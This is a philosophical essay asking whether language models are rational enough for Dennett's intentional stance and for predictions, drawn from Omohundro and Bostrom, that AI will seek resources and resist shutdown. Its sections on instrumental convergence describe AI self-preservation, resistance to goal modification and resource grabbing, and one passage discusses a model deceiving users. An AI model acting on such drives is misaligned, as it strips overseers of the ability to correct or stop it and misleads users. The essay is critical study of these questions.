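# The intentional stance, inconsistent language models and the prediction of instrumental goals

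## The question and the ideas it rests on

The intentional stance is a method of predicting what a system will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it will act rationally on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the method under that name in 1971, and people use it every day on one another, on animals and on some machines. Many arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence also rely on it. Their premise is that a future system will have some goal, and their conclusion is that it will seek resources, protect itself and resist interference, almost whatever the goal is.

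The intentional stance works well on a chess program. An opponent who knows nothing about the code can assume that the program wants to win and expect it to play the strongest move on the board. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a harder case. A model asked whether it prefers A or B may pick A, then pick B when the same options are listed in the other order. Neither a desire for A nor a desire for B fits both answers. A strange but consistent desire would not cause this problem, since a program that wants to lose at chess is about as predictable as one that wants to win. An observer could ascribe to the model a desire for whichever option comes first, but that looks more like a quirk of the mechanism than a goal, and it doesn't help predict what the model would do with money or computing power.

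### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the intentional stance by imagining someone who wants to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. One option is the physical stance, which means applying the laws of nature to the machine's actual physical state and tracing the energy of each input through the circuits until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice. People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will not respond because it isn't plugged in.

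The design stance predicts what a machine will do from what its parts are for, ignoring what they are made of. Anyone who has the program can follow its instructions and work out the machine's reply, provided that nothing malfunctions. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. People predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need physics to predict what it would do if pumped full of liquid helium.

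Even in 1971 Dennett thought the best chess computers were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the machine to make it. This is the intentional stance. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine functions as its designers intended, but it also assumes that the design is good enough for the machine to pick the best move. People can take different stances toward the same computer depending on their purpose. Its opponent can take the intentional stance, an engineer who wants to improve it can take the design stance, and someone who has to repair it can take the physical stance.

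In *True Believers* Dennett turned this into a method. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out what beliefs, and then what desires, it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. From those beliefs and desires we work out what the agent ought to do, and we predict that it will do it.

The predictor uses Dennett's rules of thumb to work out what the system ought to believe and want, without looking inside it for beliefs. The predictor assumes that the system believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. For desires, the predictor starts with the basic ones, which in people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then adds a desire for whatever the system believes is the best means to something else it wants. False beliefs and self-destructive desires are possible, but each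 needs a special explanation of how it arose.

If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict that it will go toward the cheese, without having run maze experiments. The prediction rests on two beliefs (the cat is to the left, the cheese to the right) and two desires (to eat the cheese and to avoid the cat). It also rests on the easily missed assumption that the mouse will act sensibly on what it believes and wants. Dennett argued that without this assumption, nothing rules out the mouse doing "something utterly stupid", so we can't predict anything from its beliefs and desires.

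Dennett's practical advice is to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward wherever behavior shows flaws. Critics have pressed him on how far a predictor can lower that assumption before the method stops working. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, thinks much of the account is close to true but complains of its "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality".

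Such a prediction can also fail when the system is rational. The predictor may be wrong about the system's goals or information. For example, a chess player who thinks the computer has registered that he can't see four moves ahead should expect different moves from it than a player who thinks it hasn't. Sometimes the goals and information don't single out one best move. Dennett called these predictions "very precarious" and considered it a tribute to the programmers that they came true so often.

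None of this requires a claim about consciousness. Someone who dislikes the word "belief" for a chess computer can speak of its information store and goal specifications instead, without changing the calculation. Dennett remarks that one can also refuse to take the stance toward the computer "and accept its checkmates". By 1981 he was defending the stronger claim that any system whose behavior the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them, together with rationality, predicts its actions well enough. A reader can reject interpretationism and still use the stance to make predictions. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary written for people who work on AI safety, sensibly concludes that they should argue less about whether a system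 really is an agent and more about how well the agent model fits it.

### Goals that serve almost any goal

Dennett's rule about means already contains the basic idea behind the argument about AI risk. In a version that Stich quotes, evolved creatures want to survive and procreate, so they want food, security and health, as well as wealth, power and influence. Wealth and power are on the list because they help with the rest. Two writers on advanced AI thought that this inference does not depend on evolution.

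*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, to protect their goals from modification, to protect themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro's example, which he spelled out in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript he posted in 2009, is another chess machine, this time a robot.

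Omohundro counts a system as intelligent if it attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal is and whether the system is built from neural networks or something else. A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play once it is switched off. Being switched off therefore scores very low by the robot's own values, and Omohundro predicts that it will act to prevent this, although nobody gave it a fear of death. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for chess, as they are for nearly everything, so he also predicts that the robot will try to get more of them and will not particularly care whom it hurts.

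Predicting instrumental goals follows Dennett's method, except that the observer does not know the system's ultimate goals. The observer instead asks which actions would be rational whatever those goals are.

The blank matters a good deal for Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, because he holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and on Bostrom's view a system of very great intelligence might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach. Knowing that a system is clever therefore reveals little about what it wants in the end. It may still reveal something about what it will want along the way. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that there are several things whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations",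 and that they are for this reason "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Such a means is a convergent instrumental goal. He discusses five:

- Self-preservation. An agent that is still around later can go on working for its goal.
- Goal-content integrity. An agent whose final goal somebody changes will stop working for the old one, so it has reason now to prevent the change.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information tend to improve decisions about almost anything.
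- Technological perfection. Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resource acquisition. With good enough technology an agent can put matter and energy to work for nearly any purpose.

Resistance to interference follows from the first two, since people who can shut an agent down or rewrite its goals threaten both.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis in ways that popular versions tend to leave out. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent with no easy way to gather resources may find that doing so isn't worth the effort. An agent might even change its final goals on purpose, for instance to make its promises credible to others. Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests a felt urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but no one would say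 they have a drive to do so. So here too the prediction requires only that the agent recognize its reasons and act on them, not that it have any inner experience.

Bostrom's method of prediction requires an agent to be fairly intelligent. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He thinks the method becomes more useful as intelligence grows, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve its goals. His predictions are also less specific than a chess player's prediction of a move, since he predicts only that an agent will pursue certain intermediate goals and expects a superintelligence to do so in ways that nobody foresaw.

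A means can be useful for many goals without many agents actually pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that arguments from usefulness to pursuit often assume agents that are well modeled as having goals and optimizing them. A language model's inconsistency gives some reason to doubt that this assumption holds for it.

### Preference and utility

Economists and decision theorists have a standard way of making "optimizing a goal" precise, which starts from preferences. To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher. In the simplest case, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York will choose Memphis when it can have either.

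An agent's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, it either prefers one or is indifferent because it counts them as equally good. An agent that cannot compare Memphis with Chicago, even as a tie, has incomplete preferences. Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, and New York to Chicago, should therefore prefer Memphis to Chicago. Omohundro describes a traveler who instead prefers Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in a circle, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better by his own standards.

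A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Say that a more orderly traveler assigns 10 to Memphis, 6 to New York and 0 to Chicago. The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$

Suppose a traveler assigns a utility of 10 to Memphis, 6 to New York and 0 to Chicago. A train is certain to take him to New York, while a plane has an even chance of landing in Memphis or Chicago. The train has an expected utility of 6 and the plane 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so he takes the train if he maximizes expected utility. If the chance of Memphis rises to 70 percent, the plane's expected utility is 7 and he should fly. At 60 percent he is indifferent, which is what the 6 for New York means. The utilities measure how much risk he would accept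 for a chance of reaching Memphis, as well as the order in which he ranks the three cities.

Coherence here means that an agent's preferences satisfy axioms such as completeness and transitivity. Omohundro relies on a theorem from economics that he takes to show that an agent must behave as if it maximized expected utility, or else risk losing resources for nothing. He expects self-improving machines to find and remove such weaknesses in themselves. Whether the theorem supports such a strong conclusion is disputed.

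The model that picks A in one order and B in the other is hard to reconcile with a utility function, because no such function can rank A above B and B above A unless the order of the list counts as part of the outcome. The model has not violated transitivity, which concerns preferences among three or more options, and it has not obviously violated completeness, since it gave an answer each time. But the axioms apply to a ranking, and the reversal suggests that the model may not have a single one.

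### What a language model does when it answers

A language model computes, from a stretch of text, a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Software usually then draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, so two runs from the same starting text can produce different answers. The probabilities depend on everything in the context, which is the text the model is currently processing. This includes the instructions, the conversation so far, the wording of a question and the order of its options. The context can also assign a role. A model instructed to answer as a cautious banker may well make different investments when instructed, in a fresh conversation, to answer as a reckless gambler, though the model itself hasn't changed.

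Some of these sources of variation make it harder than others to ascribe a preference to a model. If a model picks A nine times out of ten however the question is put, it seems fair to say that it prefers A, with some noise. An effect of option order is worse, because repeating the question with the options in the same order will never reveal it. Roles pose a different problem, because a model may be quite predictable both as a banker and as a gambler, yet no single set of desires predicts its choices in both roles.

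*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum essay from 2024, defends the intentional stance as the best available tool for explaining what language models do. Knowing about graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone trying to get a useful answer out of a model. Developers also trained the system to find the solution to each task, so they left no written solutions for a user to look up. The essay rests much of its case on the claim that the output is in practice indistinguishable from a human's.

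That is a decent argument for talking about what a model knows or is trying to do during a conversation. It is a weaker argument for ascribing desires that outlast the conversation, and by the essay's own account a model's goal depends on the task somebody gives it. One commenter objected that the models of the time still had "shocking gaps" in understanding, where predictions from the stance fail. Another pointed out that people in effect take different stances toward thermostats and human beings, filling in the details of each from experience, so deciding to take "the" intentional stance toward a language model settles less than it seems to.

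How rational must a system be for the intentional stance to be useful in predicting what it will do? Must it be more rational than that for us to predict that it will seek resources or resist being switched off, given that nobody has yet watched it act in the situations concerned? And are language models rational enough for these predictions, either in general or only within a single domain, run or role?

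## How much rationality the intentional stance requires

A predictor who follows Dennett's advice and keeps assuming less rationality may eventually find that the intentional stance no longer works. This could mean only that the predictions get worse. It could also mean that a system that is irrational enough has no beliefs or desires, so there is nothing for a predictor to get right.

### A starting assumption or a condition for belief

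Perfect rationality is less demanding than it sounds when it is used as a rule for making predictions. Dennett has the predictor start by assuming that people believe everything their beliefs imply and never hold two beliefs that contradict each other. Nobody could list all those implications, but the prediction only requires the system to draw the few conclusions that matter in its present situation. A mouse with a cat at one hole has to work out that the other hole is safer, whatever else it fails to work out. The predictor can still do well if the assumption is wrong fairly often, just as a pedestrian does well by assuming that drivers stop at red lights.

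Dennett sometimes made the stronger claim that rationality is a condition for having beliefs at all. In a passage of *Intentional Systems* that Stich quotes, he considers a person who avows beliefs that contradict one another. We can insist that the person can't mean what he says, or take his word for it and credit him with an irrational set of beliefs. Dennett thought that neither position was stable and that there is "no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". He compared a theory of belief that permits a fixed amount of error to an extra rule of chess, under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves counts as a legal game. Yet just before making this comparison, he granted that no actual system is ideally rational and asked only that the set of inferences it draws have "some integrity".

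The difference matters for a language model that contradicts itself. If rationality is a starting assumption, each contradiction is a failed prediction, and the predictor can tolerate some failures. If rationality is a condition for having beliefs, contradictions cast doubt on whether we can say the model believes or wants anything.

According to interpretationism, for a system to have beliefs is for its behavior to be predictable by ascribing beliefs to it. On this view, a system needs exactly as much rationality to have beliefs as it needs to be predictable in this way. We can then ask how badly a system can reason before ascribing beliefs and desires to it stops being useful.

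### Wrong change at the lemonade stand

Dennett held that when a prediction of this kind fails, people first look for something the other person didn't hear or know, or for a goal they had misjudged, and only then question his rationality. Stich thinks this is "just wrong". When a neighborhood boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

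In this everyday explanation, the boy has beliefs and desires, and his mistake lies in the reasoning that connects them. The explanation would make no sense if only ideally rational systems had beliefs. Stich adds that much of experimental psychology, which studies how people's reasoning goes wrong, would make no sense either.

Stich's best example in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) comes from that research. The psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half masked, and asked which masks they had to lift to find out whether these cards followed the rule that any card with a circle on its left half also has one on its right half. The correct choices are the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows no circle on the right, since only these could break the rule. Of 128 university students, five answered correctly.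 Many chose the card that shows a circle on the right, which can't break the rule whatever is under its mask.

The experimenters then lifted the masks on the two correct cards. Many subjects agreed that one of these cards, which they had not chosen, broke the rule, but still insisted that they had never needed to see it. They understood the instructions and defended their answer with some vigor, so it is hard to deny that they believed it.

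Dennett replied to Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that the boy's error in the lemonade case is a small exception in behavior that is otherwise rational. When a customer mentions the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised, to apologize and to hand over two more cents. We expect the surprise because we think he believed the change was right, and the apology because we think he doesn't want to cheat anyone.

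Dennett holds that when someone makes a mistake, such as a boy getting a sum wrong, there may be "no fact of the matter" about exactly which beliefs the person has at that moment. He does not think this makes belief subjective, because when and why the usual pattern breaks down is itself an objective matter.

The reply seems right about the sum. Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents and the boy gives 11 cents change from a quarter. He may believe for a moment that 25 minus 12 is 11, or he may believe that it is 13, as he would say if someone asked him slowly, and fail to use that belief. His behavior may not settle which, and it is not clear what would make either answer correct.

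The reply is less convincing about the students. They state their answer, act on it and argue for it, which is about as much evidence of a belief as anyone ever has. It may be indeterminate what they think the word "necessary" commits them to once they have seen the card that breaks the rule, but that doesn't make it indeterminate which cards they thought they had to check. So Dennett can use indeterminacy to explain what happens where two beliefs conflict, but he still has to allow that a person with conflicting beliefs has many definite ones.

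Even so, Stich readily grants that blatant inconsistency is the best evidence we could have that we have misdescribed someone's beliefs, and that as bizarre errors pile up, we become more and more reluctant to ascribe beliefs at all. He therefore concedes that ascribing beliefs requires some minimum of good reasoning, but he sets that minimum by likeness to the interpreter rather than by a norm of rationality. We can comfortably describe errors that we can imagine making ourselves, but the description breaks down when we can't.

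He illustrates the limit with Otto, a factory employee who has memorized the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. The light flashes, and Otto does nothing. Otto says he remembered the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. No board of inquiry would accept this explanation, and it would look for a hidden motive or conclude that he had been asleep.

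The two accounts differ over language models. A model may write a competent legal memo and then choose between two options according to which comes first. Few people can imagine themselves with both those abilities and that failing. On Stich's account, this strangeness is enough to make it harder to ascribe beliefs and desires to the model, while on Dennett's it matters only if it makes the predictions unreliable. Dennett's test seems better for machines, because the aim is to predict what they will do, and a system can be very unlike us and still be predictable.

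### Some of the appropriate actions, but not all

Christopher Cherniak, a philosopher whom Dennett cites on these problems, thought the argument went wrong by offering only perfect rationality or none. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) proposed a condition in between, under which an agent with a particular set of beliefs and desires "would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of those actions which are apparently appropriate". An action is apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's beliefs, it would tend to satisfy their desires. Those beliefs can be false, so running for the bus at 11:58 is apparently appropriate for someone who wrongly thinks it leaves at noon.

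Cherniak argues for the condition by elimination. Either a believer must do everything that is apparently appropriate, or it need not do any of it, or it must do some of it.

Requiring an agent to make every sound inference from its beliefs is too strong, because any real agent has limited time and memory. Even a creature that could use the resources of the whole galaxy until the end of the universe would have limits. Many mathematicians accept the axioms of number theory and want to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from them. When Cherniak wrote, none of them had been able to find out. An ideally rational agent would have inferred the conjecture if it does follow, but nobody concludes that the mathematicians don't really accept the axioms. Anyone who insisted on the ideal standard would have to stop predicting people by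 their beliefs, which Cherniak calls "a sulk because of human finitude". Trying to meet the standard would also be irrational for an agent with limited time, because checking inferences would keep it from more urgent things, such as getting out of the rain.

Requiring no rationality at all is too weak a condition for ascribing beliefs. Cherniak's example is the theory that people believe all and only the statements they would affirm. On this theory, someone could believe that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that he will drown if the dam breaks, yet never conclude that he should leave. Nothing he did could count against ascribing these beliefs to him, and ascribing them would give no reason to expect one action rather than another. Inferring a language model's desires from its answers to a questionnaire has the same problem. If a model answers that it prefers A, but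 nothing else it does ever depends on A, the answer predicts only further answers.

The remaining possibility is that a believer must do some of what is apparently appropriate. Cherniak adds that the agent must also avoid enough of the actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires, a requirement he calls negative rationality. Without it, a creature that moved at random would qualify as having any set of desires, because it would eventually do something suited to each. The requirement is a sensible precaution with systems that produce their output partly by random draws. An observer who searches thousands of transcripts and reports the ones in which a model appeared to seek money has shown little until he also reports how often it passed up an easy chance to get some.

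Dennett had already asked what determines the minimum standard of rationality if it is less than perfection. Cherniak's answer is that it depends on the psychology of the particular agent. Everyone has a rough theory of which inferences people find easy. We expect someone who knows that the landlord hates the trumpet, and who notices that he himself is playing the trumpet, to conclude that the landlord will be angry. We expect it less if the two beliefs have not come to mind together. People's memories group beliefs by the situations in which they use them, and Cherniak thinks this explains a good deal of ordinary inconsistency. For example, someone may prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* because he rarely thinks of the conflicting preferences at the same time.

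With these additions, the minimal condition is useful for predicting people. It is harder to apply to a language model, because our rough theory of which inferences are easy and which are hard comes from long experience with people. A person who can prove a theorem can nearly always count the letters in a word, but such rules can't be relied on for a system with different abilities. Anyone predicting what a model will do has to build a new theory by testing the model.

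Cherniak's condition requires only that an agent take some of the actions that would serve its desires. Meeting the condition supports the claim that a system has certain desires, but does not establish which of those actions it will take. Predicting whether a system will take a particular action, such as resisting being switched off, requires knowing more than that the system is minimally rational.

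### Patterns with exceptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) worked on a simpler version of the question of how many exceptions an ascription can survive, using printed dots instead of behavior. He started with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so that the rows together form five black squares, a pattern Dennett calls bar code. He printed six versions with different amounts of random noise. The squares are obvious in the cleanest version, which has only a few specks, but nobody can see any squares in the noisiest, although the same program produced both.

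He then asks how many bits (yes-or-no answers) it takes to transmit a version exactly. A dot-by-dot list, which he calls the bit map, takes 900. Sending the instruction for the squares and a list of the dots that depart from it often takes fewer. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Noise makes the list of exceptions longer, but the pattern is still real as long as the instruction and the list together take fewer bits than the bit map.

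Information theory allows us to put numbers on this. If a fraction $q$ of the dots depart from the pattern at random, the shortest code for the exceptions takes on average about $900 \times H(q)$ bits, where

$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$

If 1 percent of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits. If 25 percent are wrong, it takes about 730, so the pattern still saves some bits, but not many once we add those needed to describe the squares. At 50 percent, listing the exceptions takes all 900 bits and there is no pattern left.

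On this view, beliefs and desires are real in the way that the squares are real, because they allow a much shorter description of behavior. The boy's wrong change is a small exception to the pattern, like a speck among the squares. The criterion also explains why the stance is worth using even where it predicts badly. Dennett estimates that it usually rules out only about 90 percent of the legal moves in a chess game, but that still leaves far fewer moves to consider.

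Two interpreters can reasonably disagree about the same behavior, because one accepts more exceptions in return for a simpler description. Suppose that a model makes 1,000 choices between pairs of charities. One interpreter says that the model prefers the charity that saves more lives, and is wrong about 100 of the choices. Another adds a rule about how wording and option order affect the choice, and is wrong about only 40. By the same formula, specifying the exceptions takes about 469 bits for the first interpreter and about 242 for the second. The second account compresses the choices better if its extra rule takes fewer than 227 bits to state. Someone who only wants to know roughly how the model would spend a budget may still prefer the simpler one. Dennett accepts that two such schemes may be about equally good and better than any others, and that the presence of one pattern doesn't rule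 out the other.

A short description isn't worth having, though, unless we learn something from it that we didn't put into it. Dennett considers ascribing to a lectern the belief that it is at the center of the civilized world and the desire to stay there, which would make staying put perfectly rational. He rejects the ascription because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

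$H(q)$ is the same for $q$ and $1-q$, so when all the dots are wrong, specifying the exceptions takes no extra bits. White squares where the black ones should be are just as regular as the original pattern, and "bar code with every dot wrong" describes them as well as "the reverse of bar code" does. Compression shows that there is a pattern, but not which part of the description to call the pattern and which to call the error.

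### The cost of allowing for mistakes

This ambiguity is serious when we interpret behavior. Programs that learn people's preferences by watching them usually assume that people pursue those preferences fairly well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result about what happens when the program also has to learn how well people pursue their preferences.

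Their setup has three parts. A policy, $\pi$, specifies what the agent does in every situation. A reward function, $R$, specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation. A planner, $p$, is whatever turns the agent's values into behavior, including all its biases and blunders. An explanation of the agent is a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy:

$p(R) = \pi$

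An observer sees only $\pi$ and wants to know $R$. The trouble is that many pairs fit, and some of them are absurd.

Suppose a reward function gives 1 to whatever action an agent actually takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. A rational planner, which always picks the action with the highest reward, then reproduces the agent's behavior exactly. An anti-rational planner, which always picks the action with the lowest reward, does the same if the agent's actual action gets −1 instead of 1. So does a planner that ignores rewards and simply carries out the agent's policy, paired with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. The agent gets everything it wants under the first explanation, gets the opposite of what it wants under the second, and wants nothing under the third.

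More observation can't help, since the policy already covers every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that produce the policy contain enough information to compute it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. The three absurd explanations need only a few extra lines of code on top of the policy, so no explanation can be simpler than they are by more than a small fixed amount.

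A preference for simplicity probably counts against the explanation of a person's behavior that we would actually accept. That explanation would list what the person cares about and, separately, how temptation, forgetfulness and bad arithmetic interfere, which is more information than the behavior alone contains.

Even if we rule out the three absurd explanations, every sensible one has a twin. Take any planner $p$ and reward $R$ that fit, and define a new planner that first reverses the sign of the reward and then does what $p$ would do:

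$\bar{p}(R') = p(-R')$

Given the reward $-R$, this planner produces $p(R)$, the observed behavior. This second explanation is longer than the first by two minus signs. For a strong chess program, the first explanation is that it is good at chess and trying to win. The second is that it is trying to lose, but is so bad at losing that it plays the best move every time.

Nobody believes the second explanation of the chess program, because we assume from the start that a player's moves tend to serve its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call for assumptions of this kind, which they describe as normative because observation cannot supply them. The presumption of rationality in Dennett's method is one such assumption. It makes prediction convenient, but we also need it to infer anything about the program's goal from its moves.

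The choice matters even if both explanations predict the same moves, because people use ascribed goals to predict what a system will do after it changes. Suppose engineers improve the program's planning. If it was trying to win, it will now win more often, but if it was trying to lose, a good enough improvement will make it start losing. People often argue about future AI by reasoning from what present systems seem to want to what more capable ones would do, so their arguments depend on this choice even when nobody states it.

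Requiring less rationality therefore makes it harder to test whether an ascription of a goal is right, because an interpreter can use each kind of error he allows to explain away behavior that doesn't fit the goal. If an observer knows independently that the boy is bad at sums, the wrong change isn't evidence against his honesty. But if the observer can invent a bias whenever he needs one, no amount of short change would show that the boy is a cheat.

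### An error or a second goal

At least five explanations fit the answers of a model that picks whichever of A and B is listed first. They predict different behavior when the model can act to bring about A or B without being given a list.

| What the model wants | How well it chooses | What it would do without a list |
|---|---|---|
| A | Well, except that it errs when B comes first | Bring about A |
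| B | Well, except that it errs when A comes first | Bring about B |
| To name the first option | Perfectly | No prediction |
| To name the last option | As badly as possible | No prediction |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule | No prediction |

One could also say that the model has two goals, A and B, and that the order of the list activates one or the other. This description predicts no more than the fixed rule does unless something besides the order shows which goal is active.

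Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) works out how behavior might decide such questions. Under what Bennett calls the unity condition, we are entitled to speak of beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it meets a trace of one chemical, saying that it wants food adds nothing to a description of the trigger. But if the animal runs, swims, climbs and digs in response to all sorts of smells and sounds, and these episodes have in common only that each tends to get it food, the condition is met.

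On the evidence so far, the explanation that the model wants to name the first option fails this test. A single feature of the input goes with a single kind of output, so the trigger is enough to explain every case. The goal was chosen to fit the behavior, like the lectern's desire to stay put.

Bennett also explains when we may call something a mistake. In his example, an animal snaps up flies and sometimes a bit of bark that the wind blows past. It may want flies and take the bark for one, or it may want anything small and dark, in which case it has made no mistake. Bennett advises looking at what else the animal does about flies and bark. If it catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it wants flies, and it snapped up the bark by mistake.

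The same test would work on the model. Researchers could let it write a free answer, ask it to divide a budget, or give it a task in which an early step makes A or B possible later. If it works toward A in all of these, and favors B only when B comes first in a list, there is a good case that it wants A and that the list format interferes with its choice. If it works toward B just as steadily in some other recognizable kind of situation, a second goal is the better explanation. The model may also do neither. Bennett allows that some behavior doesn't deserve an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, and that sometimes we can't tell what to ascribe. This matters little when it affects only one part of an animal's behavior, since the rest supports plenty of ascriptions, but it is a bigger problem for a system whose other behavior is equally in doubt.

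None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann. An observer who took the model to be anti-rational could still describe all the new evidence as a series of failed attempts to avoid A. Bennett's method rules out that description from the start by assuming that an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants, a rule he considers "so right that it is analytic". An observer who accepts this rule can use varied evidence to tell errors from goals.

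Bennett also requires an explanation of why an animal's habits all tend toward food. Without one, the fact that it has got food in many ways is no reason to expect it to get food in a new way. Evolution can explain this tendency, because the animal's ancestors survived by getting food, and so can learning, if the animal repeats what has worked before. The natural counterpart for a language model is training. There is some reason to expect a model to find a new way to bring about A if training rewarded it for doing so in many different ways, but much less reason to expect it to pursue A if training only shaped its answers to questions.

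### When neither beliefs nor goals are fixed

Bennett's animal at least has to eat, so anyone who watches it can assume that it wants food and work out from its movements where it thinks the food is. We do the same with people. A car salesman works on commission, so when he praises a car he knows is faulty, we can easily tell what he believes and what he wants. In general, we can infer a system's beliefs from its actions if we know its goals, and its goals if we know its beliefs.

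With a language model, we may know neither its beliefs nor its goals. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda describe this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). A deception detector is a method for telling when an AI system is trying to mislead someone. Testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are not yet available. To label a false answer as deceptive, a researcher has to establish that the model believed something else and that it gave the answer in order to mislead. Each of those claims depends on the other, and both are uncertain.

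Suppose a model warns one user against taking a drug with alcohol, then wrongly tells another that the combination is safe. It may have got the second question wrong because of how the user phrased it. It may have the right information and be telling the second user what he wants to hear. It may be playing a careless friend because something in the conversation suggested that role. Or it may have no stable belief about the drug. The false answer alone doesn't distinguish these cases. It would be evidence of a false belief if we knew that the model was trying to be accurate, and of some aim other than accuracy if we knew that it had the right belief.

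Dennett's rules of thumb for filling in beliefs and desires help less with language models than with mice. A model's training text contains many truths, but also the falsehoods that people have written about the same subjects, and a model has no biological needs from which we could infer its desires. We could infer them from what its developers intended only by assuming that training gave the model those goals, which is usually what people arguing about AI risk disagree about.

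Stich doubted that the rules were clear even for animals. Should a frog believe that there is a fly to its right, or only that there is food there? Should it want as many offspring as possible? He thought that we have little idea what such questions mean. This mostly doesn't matter to biologists, since a frog that sees a fly will flick out its tongue whichever belief we ascribe to it. For a language model, the beliefs or desires we ascribe can change the prediction. A model that wants to be accurate and one that wants to please will give different answers only when the truth is unwelcome.

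Researchers can narrow the possible combinations of belief and desire by fixing one of the two. They can give a model a clear goal for the length of a task, or give it a fact and check that it can use the fact elsewhere. They can then test whether ascribing that goal or belief predicts what the model does next. Such a test still assumes that the model's actions within the task tend to serve its goal, but it doesn't require a single set of beliefs and desires to hold across everything the model writes.

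## What a prediction of convergent instrumental goals assumes

A researcher who gives a model a task at least knows what the model is supposed to be trying to do. Someone who predicts that a future AI system will seek resources doesn't know its goals and hasn't seen it make any choices. They can start from the fact that resources are useful, but they need further assumptions to predict what the system will do.

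### From a useful means to a catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when they argue about AI risk. Goal realization is the claim that certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue those means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom's thesis is that goal realization is true and implies goal pursuit.

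Goal realization requires no rationality at all. A spare key would help a forgetful man get into his house even if it never occurs to him to have one cut. Rationality comes in at the step to goal pursuit, because we can't say what agents will do without assuming something about how they respond to what would help them. (Even goal realization has its critics. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that two leading kinds of account don't support the dangerous conclusions.)

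Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, draws the same distinction between what would be useful to him and what he is likely to try to get. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail.

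Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire wealth and technology with far fewer downsides. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small is assuming something about its desires. This seems right about downsides such as lost time or harm to others, but less so about the risk of failure. Whatever an agent wants, it is more likely to succeed at making money if it is better at it, so greater ability makes it somewhat more likely to try.

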